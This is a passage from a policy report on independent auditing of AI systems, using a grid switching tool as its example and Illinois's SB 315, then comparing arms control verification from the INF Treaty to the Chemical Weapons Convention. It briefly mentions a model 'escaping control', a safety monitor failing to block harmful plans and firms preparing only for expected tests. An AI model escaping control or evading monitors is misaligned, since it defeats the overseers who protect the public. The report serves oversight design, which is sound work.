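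Britain's rules cover more kinds of AI than the American ones, and they are based on the whole system, not only on whether it can fire a weapon. Congress gets more information than Parliament, because US law requires a named official to report to it on whether major weapons work. British defence has no direct equivalent of that official.

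## Who should appoint the auditors, and what should follow a finding?

Contractors in the Pentagon's CMMC scheme choose and pay the firms that assess them, and companies in many other industries do the same. Even without a bribe, an auditor who wants to be hired again may accept a doubtful explanation, test only easy cases, or wait to record a fault until the client has fixed it. Clients can also shop around, so lenient firms may win business from strict ones.

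### The Gujarat trial

Strong evidence of the problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have had to hire private environmental auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year randomised trial that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

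1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Plants under the usual system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more.

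Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles from boilers, but re-checks found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the limit. Low prices help to explain these errors. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and many auditors were probably charging too little to take all the measurements.

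The changes made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining the trial.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, though a few very dirty plants account for part of this. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which may be because plants slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on cleaning up. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per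 cent of cases just above it.

### Would the same changes work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries, and that the effect could weaken after two years if the re-checkers colluded with the auditors.

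The failure of the old system may be the most useful lesson for AI. Gujarat already required auditors to have technical qualifications, recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify auditors for false reports. Most proposals for AI auditors include similar rules. Gujarat's rules didn't prevent widespread false reporting while plants chose and paid their auditors and hardly anyone repeated the measurements.

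Re-checks would suit some parts of an AI audit better than others. For the switching tool, a second auditor could hash the same files, re-run the same logged inputs and trace the same routes to a breaker, and should get the same answers. But the second auditor could not repeat the first auditor's observations of staff on a past night shift. An accuracy bonus might therefore push auditors towards work that can be re-checked and away from watching staff.

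AI auditors would also need more frequent re-checks because each does fewer audits. A Gujarat team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a one in five chance of a re-check, a team that falsified all 15 reports would have a 96 per cent chance of facing at least one re-check. A team that audits three AI systems a year would have only a 49 per cent chance. To raise that to 96 per cent, the regulator would have to re-check about two in every three audits.

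A regulator also has to act on honest reports. NERC has no requirement for the quality of the switching tool's advice, so if an auditor truthfully reported that the advice was bad, the company might not have to do anything about it.

### Who should choose the auditor?

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator appoints and pays the auditor | It is quick, and the operator can find someone who knows its equipment | The auditor may fear losing the client |
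| The regulator assigns a private auditor and pays from a common fund | The operator can't shop for leniency | The regulator has to judge competence and set a fair fee |
| State employees carry out the audit | They can hold clearances and use legal powers | The state may be slow to recruit, and may run the system itself |
| Evaluators work inside the organisation for months or years | They see changes as they happen | They may start to think like colleagues, and the host controls their daily access |

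Stein and colleagues compared nine American audit regimes and found that public bodies do more of the work themselves when the information is sensitive, compliance is expensive to check, the risks are uncertain and a failure could hurt outsiders. For aircraft, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body supervises them. The comparison didn't measure how well the audits performed, so it doesn't show which arrangement works best.

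For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, while private firms could do most security and governance audits under public supervision. Stein and colleagues also suggest that an authority choose the firm with the right expertise from a pool, and that public money and industry fees fund the system.

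A pool would suit the switching tool. Grid companies could pay into a fund according to their size, and the regulator could pick a competent firm at random for each audit. If the state owns the grid company, an auditor from the ministry that runs it wouldn't be a third party. For a weapon, the auditors would probably have to be state employees, ideally ones who report to the legislature rather than the defence ministry.

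Embedded evaluators make most sense for a system that changes every week. They should answer to an employer outside the host organisation, and a different team should periodically repeat some of their work.

### Accreditation, clearance, liability and rotation

Random assignment works only if every firm in the pool can do the job. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialities. An auditor of the switching tool would need to understand power flows, machine learning, network security and control room work. Few people know all four, so accreditation should cover teams and allow firms to combine. The accreditor could give candidates a replica with known faults and count how many they find, which would test them better than a written exam.

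Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Some of the group work for organisations that evaluate or test products and could benefit from more audits. This is a reason to let people without that interest set the fees and the minimum amount of work, but not to reject the proposals.

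Security clearances take time, so the regulator should sponsor them before it needs the auditors. It could clear a few teams each year and share them among electricity, finance and defence. But a small pool makes random assignment less useful, because a company may be able to guess which team is coming.

Brundage and colleagues favour protecting auditors from liability if they act in good faith and follow accepted practice. The vendor of the switching tool shouldn't be able to sue over an honest finding that its model overloads lines. But an auditor who invents test results should be liable for the resulting harm, and the grid company should remain responsible for how it uses the tool, whatever the audit concludes.

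Rotation limits how close auditors and clients become, but each new team has to learn the system from scratch. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where that learning is expensive. The regulator could assign a team to the grid company for three years and replace its members at different times, so that someone always knows the system.

### A compliance protocol, step by step

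Suppose an auditor tests 300 grid states with high solar output on a replica. In six of them the switching tool recommends a plan that would overload a line, and the separate monitor fails to block it. The auditor could handle the case as follows:

1. **Scope.** Before any testing, the auditor, the company and the regulator agree in writing on the requirements, the software versions, the sites and the access. The auditor can widen the scope on discovering something dangerous.
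2. **Evidence request.** The auditor asks the company and its vendor for complete lists, logs and test records by a fixed date. The report names anything they refuse to supply.
3. **Sampling.** The auditor chooses the cases after the company has finalised its lists, and doesn't reveal them in advance. Here the sample includes extra grid states with high solar output because the vendor's training data has few of them.
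4. **Draft finding.** The auditor writes down the requirement, the six failures, how to reproduce them and the conditions in which they occurred.
5. **Operator's reply.** The company has ten working days to correct factual errors. It might show that two of the six states used a wrong line limit in the replica. It can't negotiate the conclusion, and the auditor includes its reply in the report.
6. **Severity grade.** The auditor grades the finding by the possible harm, how often the fault occurs and whether another protection would stop it.
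7. **Deadline.** The grade determines how long the company has to fix the problem and what it must do in the meantime.
8. **Re-test.** The auditor tests the corrected system on new cases, preferably with someone who didn't do the original test.
9. **Report to the regulator.** The regulator receives the full report, including faults the company has already fixed, along with the draft. Comparing the two shows whether the auditor softened anything after the company's reply.
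10. **Limited publication.** The public learns who did the audit, who paid, what access the auditor had, how many findings there were at each grade and which are overdue. Network maps and instructions for triggering a fault stay secret.

An auditor who finds an immediate danger should tell the control room and the regulator the same day, without waiting for the reply.

The grades might look like this, though the deadlines are only examples:

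| Grade | Example | Deadline | Use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The tool can operate a breaker without an engineer | Containment within hours, and a repair before normal use resumes | The company cuts the route or suspends the tool |
| Major | The tool recommends overloads when solar output is high, and the monitor misses them | 30 days | Engineers don't use the tool in those conditions |
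| Minor | Two engineers' training records are missing | 90 days | Normal use continues |

The re-test needs new cases because the vendor may have corrected only the original six. If all six failures stand, the tool failed in 2 per cent of the sample. By the rule used for clean test runs, 150 new cases without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is now below about 2 per cent. The auditor would need about 1,500 such cases, all with high solar output, to show that the rate is below 0.2 per cent.

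### When should a finding suspend use?

A finding should lead to suspension when the system could cause serious harm before the repair is finished and no temporary limit would reliably prevent that harm. An unexplained change to the system's files can also justify suspension, but a missing training record doesn't unless it is one of many signs that staff can't supervise the system.

The switching tool is easy to suspend because it only gives advice. The company hides the tool's plans, and the engineers use their ordinary methods. An automatic system that keeps supply and demand in balance is harder to suspend, because an abrupt shutdown could cause a blackout. The same problem arises with a bank's fraud filter or a ship's missile defences.

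In these cases the operator should compare the risk of leaving the system on with that of the fallback. Suppose a faulty balancing system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious failure each hour, and an unprepared night crew working by hand has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Over 12 hours, the risk is about 0.12 per cent with the system and 1.2 per cent with the crew. Leaving the system on until more staff arrive in the morning would be safer.

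This comparison doesn't work if an intruder may control the system, because its past failure rate is then weak evidence of what it will do next. The operator may have to disconnect the system immediately and accept a smaller, planned power cut.

If the operator can wait, it could shut the system down in stages:

1. It freezes the software version and blocks remote access, so that the fault can't change.
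2. It limits the system to small actions within a range that staff have checked.
3. It brings in extra staff and starts the fallback alongside the AI system.
4. It hands over one region or function at a time, preferably when demand is low.
5. It disconnects the AI system only after the fallback has run steadily for an agreed period.

The auditor should be able to recommend suspending an AI system but shouldn't operate the controls. The regulator can order the suspension and set a deadline, while the person in charge of the control room chooses the safest moment to carry it out. The auditor should check for a working fallback before anything goes wrong, and treat the lack of one as a serious finding.

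### What the law requires of AI developers

Illinois has gone further than any other American state. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

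The audits cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies. The auditor must be competent in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the company must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit.

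The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, the company's internal controls, the methods used and any conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Morrison Foerster says the state agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted version, so these officials may know less than the company about what went wrong. Civil penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

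The ban on fees that depend on the result removes one way to buy a favourable report. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch auditors the following year. The summaries of the law don't describe random assignment of auditors or routine re-checks, which were central to the Gujarat reform.

SB 315 doesn't cover the transmission company's control room. The vendor of a small switching model would almost certainly fall below both thresholds. If a utility built an agent on a leading company's language model, the audit would cover that company's framework but not the utility's permissions, data or staff. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and the model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful supervision in an attack or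 serious crime, or escaped control. A blackout caused by an engineer who accepted bad advice would probably not count, however severe it was. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would also leave out much military use.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose similar duties on these developers, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither requires independent audits. Illinois would let a company follow an equivalent federal standard instead, if it includes audits at least as rigorous.

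California legislators introduced two bills in 2025 on who should audit AI. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. This would encourage developers to seek certification, but a lenient certifier could weaken the rights of people harmed by a model. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help operators find an auditor but wouldn't stop them from choosing the most lenient one.

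The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether companies keep to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to accept embedded evaluators. They could see much more than METR's investigators saw in six days at OpenAI, if they can choose what to examine, publish unwelcome findings and keep their jobs afterwards. But an evaluator at a developer's offices can't see how a bank or a grid company has connected the model to its systems, so operators still have to arrange their own audits.

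### Box-ticking, too few auditors and false assurance

Critics of compulsory audits argue that they turn into box-ticking. SB 315 is open to this criticism. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the bill has companies show that they comply with their own standards, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The law firm Cooley (2026) still sees an important change, since companies will have to demonstrate that their processes work as intended rather than just describe them. This is better than an unchecked promise, but an audit of a power grid or a weapon should use requirements approved by someone other than the operator or vendor. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose their own tests, which makes it harder to prepare only for the expected ones.

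The shortage of auditors is a more immediate problem. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. If the law requires more audits than competent people can carry out, weak firms will do the rest. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, but their reports were still unreliable. Regulators can start with the systems that could do the most harm and use scarce specialists only where necessary. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT and security auditors already have many of the skills needed to examine the systems around a model, such as access controls and logs. For the switching tool, these auditors could do most of the work on permissions and file identity.

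A bad audit can also be worse than none, because engineers may question a certified tool less and a regulator may inspect it less often. Even a good audit goes out of date. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major AI models appeared about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss two or three releases. Expiry conditions and a clear statement of the auditor's access reduce these risks if people read them. The regulator could also publish how often re-checks contradicted each audit firm, so operators and the public would know which firms' reports to doubt.

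## How have arms control treaties verified compliance?

No one can order the United States or Russia to stop using a weapon the way a regulator can order a transmission company to stop using its switching tool, so states that limit their weapons have to agree in advance how they will check each other and handle disputes. The results have varied widely. American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy its declared medium-range missiles, while international inspectors regularly visited Iraq in the 1980s without learning that it was trying to build a nuclear bomb.

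### From declaration to response

Most of these treaties follow a similar sequence:

1. Each state declares what it holds and where, and reports changes.
2. Other states monitor it from outside with satellites, radar and electronic surveillance, which negotiators call "national technical means". Treaties often ban interference with them.
3. Inspectors visit and compare the declaration with what they find.
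4. If something doesn't match, they ask the state to explain it.
5. Governments judge whether the state has broken the treaty.
6. They respond, for example with diplomatic pressure, sanctions, new weapons of their own or withdrawal.

The text of the treaty matters at every step because it defines what inspectors should count as a violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes the judgement in the fifth step as essentially political. The evidence usually has gaps, and a government may have reasons to overlook a violation or exploit one.

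No third party judges compliance with arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow. Each government analyses the evidence itself and takes its questions to a joint commission, as Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*. Under treaties with many members, an international agency often carries out the inspections, but the members decide how to respond if it finds non-compliance. Dorn and Scott (2000) recommend that such an agency carry out the same basic inspections in every member state and reserve special investigations for cases with credible evidence of a violation. Otherwise, the states it visits most will complain of discrimination.

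### Nitze's standard

No inspection system can catch every violation, so negotiators need to know how much verification is enough. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, gave the Senate the best-known answer. According to Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*, he defined verification as effective if one side can detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

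Under this standard, the amount of monitoring a treaty needs depends on how quickly the other side can respond. Suppose a state secretly builds five extra missiles a month and needs 100 to change the military balance, which would take 20 months. If its rival needs 12 months to respond, the rival has to discover the programme within the first eight. With a 25 per cent chance of noticing it each month, the rival has about a 90 per cent chance of finding out in time. If the response takes 18 months, the rival has only two months to discover the programme, and the same monitoring gives it a 44 per cent chance.

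Small violations can add up, and a state may use them to test how others react. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker therefore told the Senate that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

Detecting violations is of little use if nobody acts on them. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quotes the strategist Fred Iklé, who argued in 1961 that a country that cheats fears the victim's reaction more than discovery, and that democracies might find it politically hard to react. Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, consider enforcement a harder problem than verification for a world without nuclear weapons.

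### Counting plutonium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's goal, which resembles Nitze's standard, is timely detection of the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms.

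Inspectors start with the plant's accounts of its nuclear material. The opening stock plus deliveries minus shipments should equal the closing stock, and they check the figures by counting, weighing and taking samples. This works well at an ordinary power reactor, where fuel arrives in numbered assemblies, but much less well at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium and then moves the liquid through pipes and tanks.

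Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with a typical error of 1 per cent, which is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In about one year in three, the accounts would be out by more than 80 kilograms even if nobody had taken anything. To limit false alarms to one year in 20, inspectors would have to set their threshold at a shortfall of about 130 kilograms. A thief who took 8 kilograms would then set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if nothing had been taken.

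Balancing the accounts every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. About 667 kilograms pass through in a month, so a 1 per cent error is just under 7 kilograms, and the same test would detect a sudden loss of 8 kilograms about one time in three. A thief who took less than a kilogram each month would probably still escape notice.

The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras. Inspectors record the random scratches inside one common type of metal seal before fixing it to a container. When they remove the seal, they compare the scratches with the record to check that nobody has replaced it. Cameras watch the ponds and doorways through which material would have to pass. These methods can reveal a theft too small to show in the accounts, but inspectors can install them only at sites they know about.

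### Iraq and North Korea

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites about twice a year and correctly confirmed that the declared material was still there. They did not check whether Iraq had declared everything. Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at a site the inspectors knew, but they had no routine right to enter those buildings. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found the programme within months.

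A year later the IAEA did find an incomplete declaration. North Korea said that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. IAEA laboratories analysed samples from its plant. One form of plutonium turns into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows how long ago North Korea separated the plutonium. The samples indicated that it had done so several times, in different years. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, but couldn't say whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

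American satellite images showed two sites that might hold waste from the hidden work. The IAEA relied on a member state for these images, and the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes that international organisations have tended to lag behind in such technology. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded to inspect the two sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. Baker and colleagues write that in nuclear non-proliferation, others can presume such a refusal indicates a violation.

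The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the North's plutonium production but collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors detected the problem early enough by Nitze's standard, but the response failed.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. States that join must declare much more, including uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of equipment such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. But the states that cause most concern can stay out or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021. A small centrifuge plant can also fit inside an ordinary-looking industrial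 building, so the IAEA still needs some clue about where to look.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because one banned missile found after the deadline is enough to show a violation, and inspectors don't need to know how many others exist. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), no earlier US treaty had let American inspectors onto Soviet soil or Soviet inspectors into the United States.

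The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of missiles and launchers, inspected each other's bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. American inspectors also kept a permanent post outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. The factory still made a permitted long-range missile that partly resembled a banned one, so the inspectors X-rayed missiles as they left. In March 1990 the Soviets refused to allow the X-rays for ten days, until the Americans changed their procedures.

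By May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles, which could carry 3,154 warheads. Hafemeister examined six Soviet violations on an official American list, including two missiles left at a base after they should have been removed, and judged that none was militarily significant. He attributed most of the six to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) observes that unintentional violations tend to be resolved once they are raised, but a deliberate violator has to be shown that cheating will do it more harm than good.

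A more serious gap was that the Soviet Union had transferred 72 of its shorter-range missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria and left them off its lists. The United States learned of them by accident in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. American negotiators had never asked about such transfers, partly because they didn't want to discuss similar missiles in West Germany. As in Iraq, inspectors had carefully checked the declared items, but others had not been declared.

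Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed, but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that the treaty had become vulnerable without inspections. Their absence is probably part of the explanation, but Podvig and Woolf point out that the old procedures were designed for 1980s missiles, not for checking the range of a new one.

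The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed tests of sea- and air-launched missiles at longer ranges, even from a fixed launcher on land. The United States believed that Russia had tested the 9M729 missile in this way and then put it on mobile launchers, which the treaty banned. Russia denied that it was the same missile. The treaty's joint commission didn't discuss the dispute until late 2016, and the United States didn't name the missile until late 2017. The United States shared its evidence with some NATO allies but not with Russia or the public. It withdrew in 2019, and the treaty ended.

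### A radar and a red box

An earlier dispute, over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, ended better. The treaty required each country to build new early-warning radars at the edge of its territory, facing outwards, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space.

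Both sides at least agreed on where the radar was and which way it faced. Three members of Congress who visited in 1987 largely agreed that it would be no good for directing missile defences, but its position still broke the treaty. American officials warned that the Senate might not approve a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood, and in 1989 President Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it.

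The United States handled a potentially more important case very differently. The START treaty of 1991 prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested a version of its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. New types were supposed to look different, but the RS-24 was essentially identical to the Topol-M. The joint commission agreed that Russia would attach a red box to the front of the RS-24's container so that inspectors could tell the two apart.

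Podvig and Woolf argue that the RS-24 missile could count as a militarily significant violation, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise couldn't have. The United States never formally raised the missile as a violation, but it pressed its complaint about the radar, which had little military value, for six years. Nitze's standard is therefore more useful for designing a verification system than for predicting what governments will do with the evidence.

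### New START

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellite images show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The treaty therefore required each side to declare the number of warheads on each deployed missile, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as a first for arms control.

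Under New START, every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifying number. If inspectors found a missile whose number belonged at a different base, or wasn't in the records at all, Russia or the United States would have had to explain it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch. The notice requirement replaced the permanent inspection post there.

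Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors picked one missile to examine. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as each warhead had its own cover and the inspectors could count them.

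Each inspection samples only one missile, but repeated inspections make cheating more likely to be found. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, a single random inspection would have a 10 per cent chance of finding one, ten inspections would have a 65 per cent chance, and 20 inspections over two years would have an 88 per cent chance. A state caught cheating would also struggle to explain the result, because the base had just stated the number of warheads on that particular missile.

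New START's negotiators accepted some inaccuracy to keep counting simple. NTI's *New START Treaty* explains that each bomber counted as one warhead, even though it could carry several. Each side could therefore have more warheads ready for use than the limit of 1,550 without breaking the treaty.

Inspections worked smoothly at first. In the first year, each side used all 18 of its inspections, and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Ifft, writing on how to verify nuclear agreements, says both countries had high confidence in their counts of deployed missiles, bombers and warheads.

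The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted New START inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. In August 2022, after the United States restricted Russian travel over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally barred inspectors. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits on weapons. The United States stopped sending its own data and notifications that June. Both sides could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but neither could open a missile to check its warheads.

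### After New START

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. This removed all caps on the two largest nuclear arsenals for the first time in more than half a century, according to Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says Washington didn't take up the offer because it didn't want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own.

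Accounts of what followed differ. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant says the United States and Russia had no tacit understandings left. Even if the deal existed, it would have run out in August, and there is no sign that it included inspections.

President Trump wants a pact that would also cap China's warheads. China has more than 600, against over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and has long said the other two should make large cuts first. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since New START expired. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that officials had expected little. The White House said the three countries would hold talks on reducing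 nuclear risks, but Kang found no concrete agreement in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

A long gap between treaties could make the next one harder to verify. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, warns that with talks stalled, future negotiators may lack the necessary skills. New START's negotiators included former inspectors, who knew which procedures had caused trouble at real bases.

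### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Members declare their stockpiles and certain chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's own inspectors watched the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The United States finished destroying the last of these stockpiles in July 2023.

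Routine inspections also cover the chemical industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Inspectors check that a plant makes what it declared and isn't secretly producing the most dangerous substances. The OPCW carries out about 240 of these inspections in a normal year, covering only a fraction of the thousands of plants it could inspect.

The convention also covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host can protect unrelated secrets through managed access, which means agreeing with the inspectors on limits such as covering equipment or closing rooms, but it must then make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion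 by other means.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has publicly accused several members of violations. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned of the site. The host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to four and a half days after they arrive in the country, which may be long enough to clean a small laboratory. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can claim that they have cleared it. The accused state may also respond by demanding an inspection of its accuser. The first request will seem more hostile the longer states go without using the procedure.

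Syria probably would not have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and given up its declared chemicals without the threat of force and pressure from its ally Russia. In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of these left the country in June 2014, during a civil war.

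Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. OPCW specialists found traces of undeclared substances, and Syria repeatedly changed its account. Its forces also kept using sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so inspectors couldn't treat possession as a violation and had to investigate whether it had been used as a weapon.

A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several chemical attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention then voted to let the OPCW identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a weak penalty for gassing civilians. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might be connected with the old programme, far more than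 Assad's government had declared.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union joined and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

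Material accounting would be almost useless for germs. Bacteria that divide every half hour can multiply a millionfold in ten hours, so a state could destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it from one hidden vial. The same fermentation tanks can make a vaccine or a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention also permits work with dangerous germs for protective purposes, so a violation may depend on the scientists' intent.

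From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to check compliance. It would have required them to declare relevant facilities, such as high-security laboratories, and accept short visits there. Members could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its defences against biological attack.

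The first argument was largely right, since a short visit would rarely have proved that a laboratory was making weapons. But visits could have made cheating riskier, because a secret programme would have had to keep its staff, records and cover story consistent. Apart from the American decision, other members still disagreed about many passages, and some wanted looser controls on exports of biological equipment in return for accepting the protocol. Members formed a new working group in 2022 whose subjects include verification, but it had produced no inspection system by the end of 2025.

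### How Open Skies members certified each other's cameras

States can distrust an inspector's equipment as much as the inspector. The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take pictures. Hosts feared that visiting aircraft would carry better cameras than the treaty allowed, and visitors who used the host's aircraft feared that the host had degraded the camera.

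The members therefore certified each aircraft and its sensors together. Specialists from any member state could examine the equipment on the ground. The aircraft then flew over test targets at various heights, and the specialists studied the pictures to find the lowest height at which the camera showed no detail smaller than 30 centimetres, the treaty's limit. The host could inspect the aircraft again before each mission, and its staff joined the flight. Other members could obtain copies of the pictures, so they did not have to rely on the visitor's description.

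Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 flights, and their procedure for certifying aircraft and sensors is a useful precedent for any device that rivals must both trust, including proposed monitors for AI chips. Certification could still become political. In 2018 the United States at first refused to approve a new Russian aircraft with digital cameras, but later approved it. The cameras' low resolution also made agreement easier, because many satellites could already capture more detail. The United States left the treaty in 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over some areas, and Russia left the following year.

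### Why some treaties worked better than others

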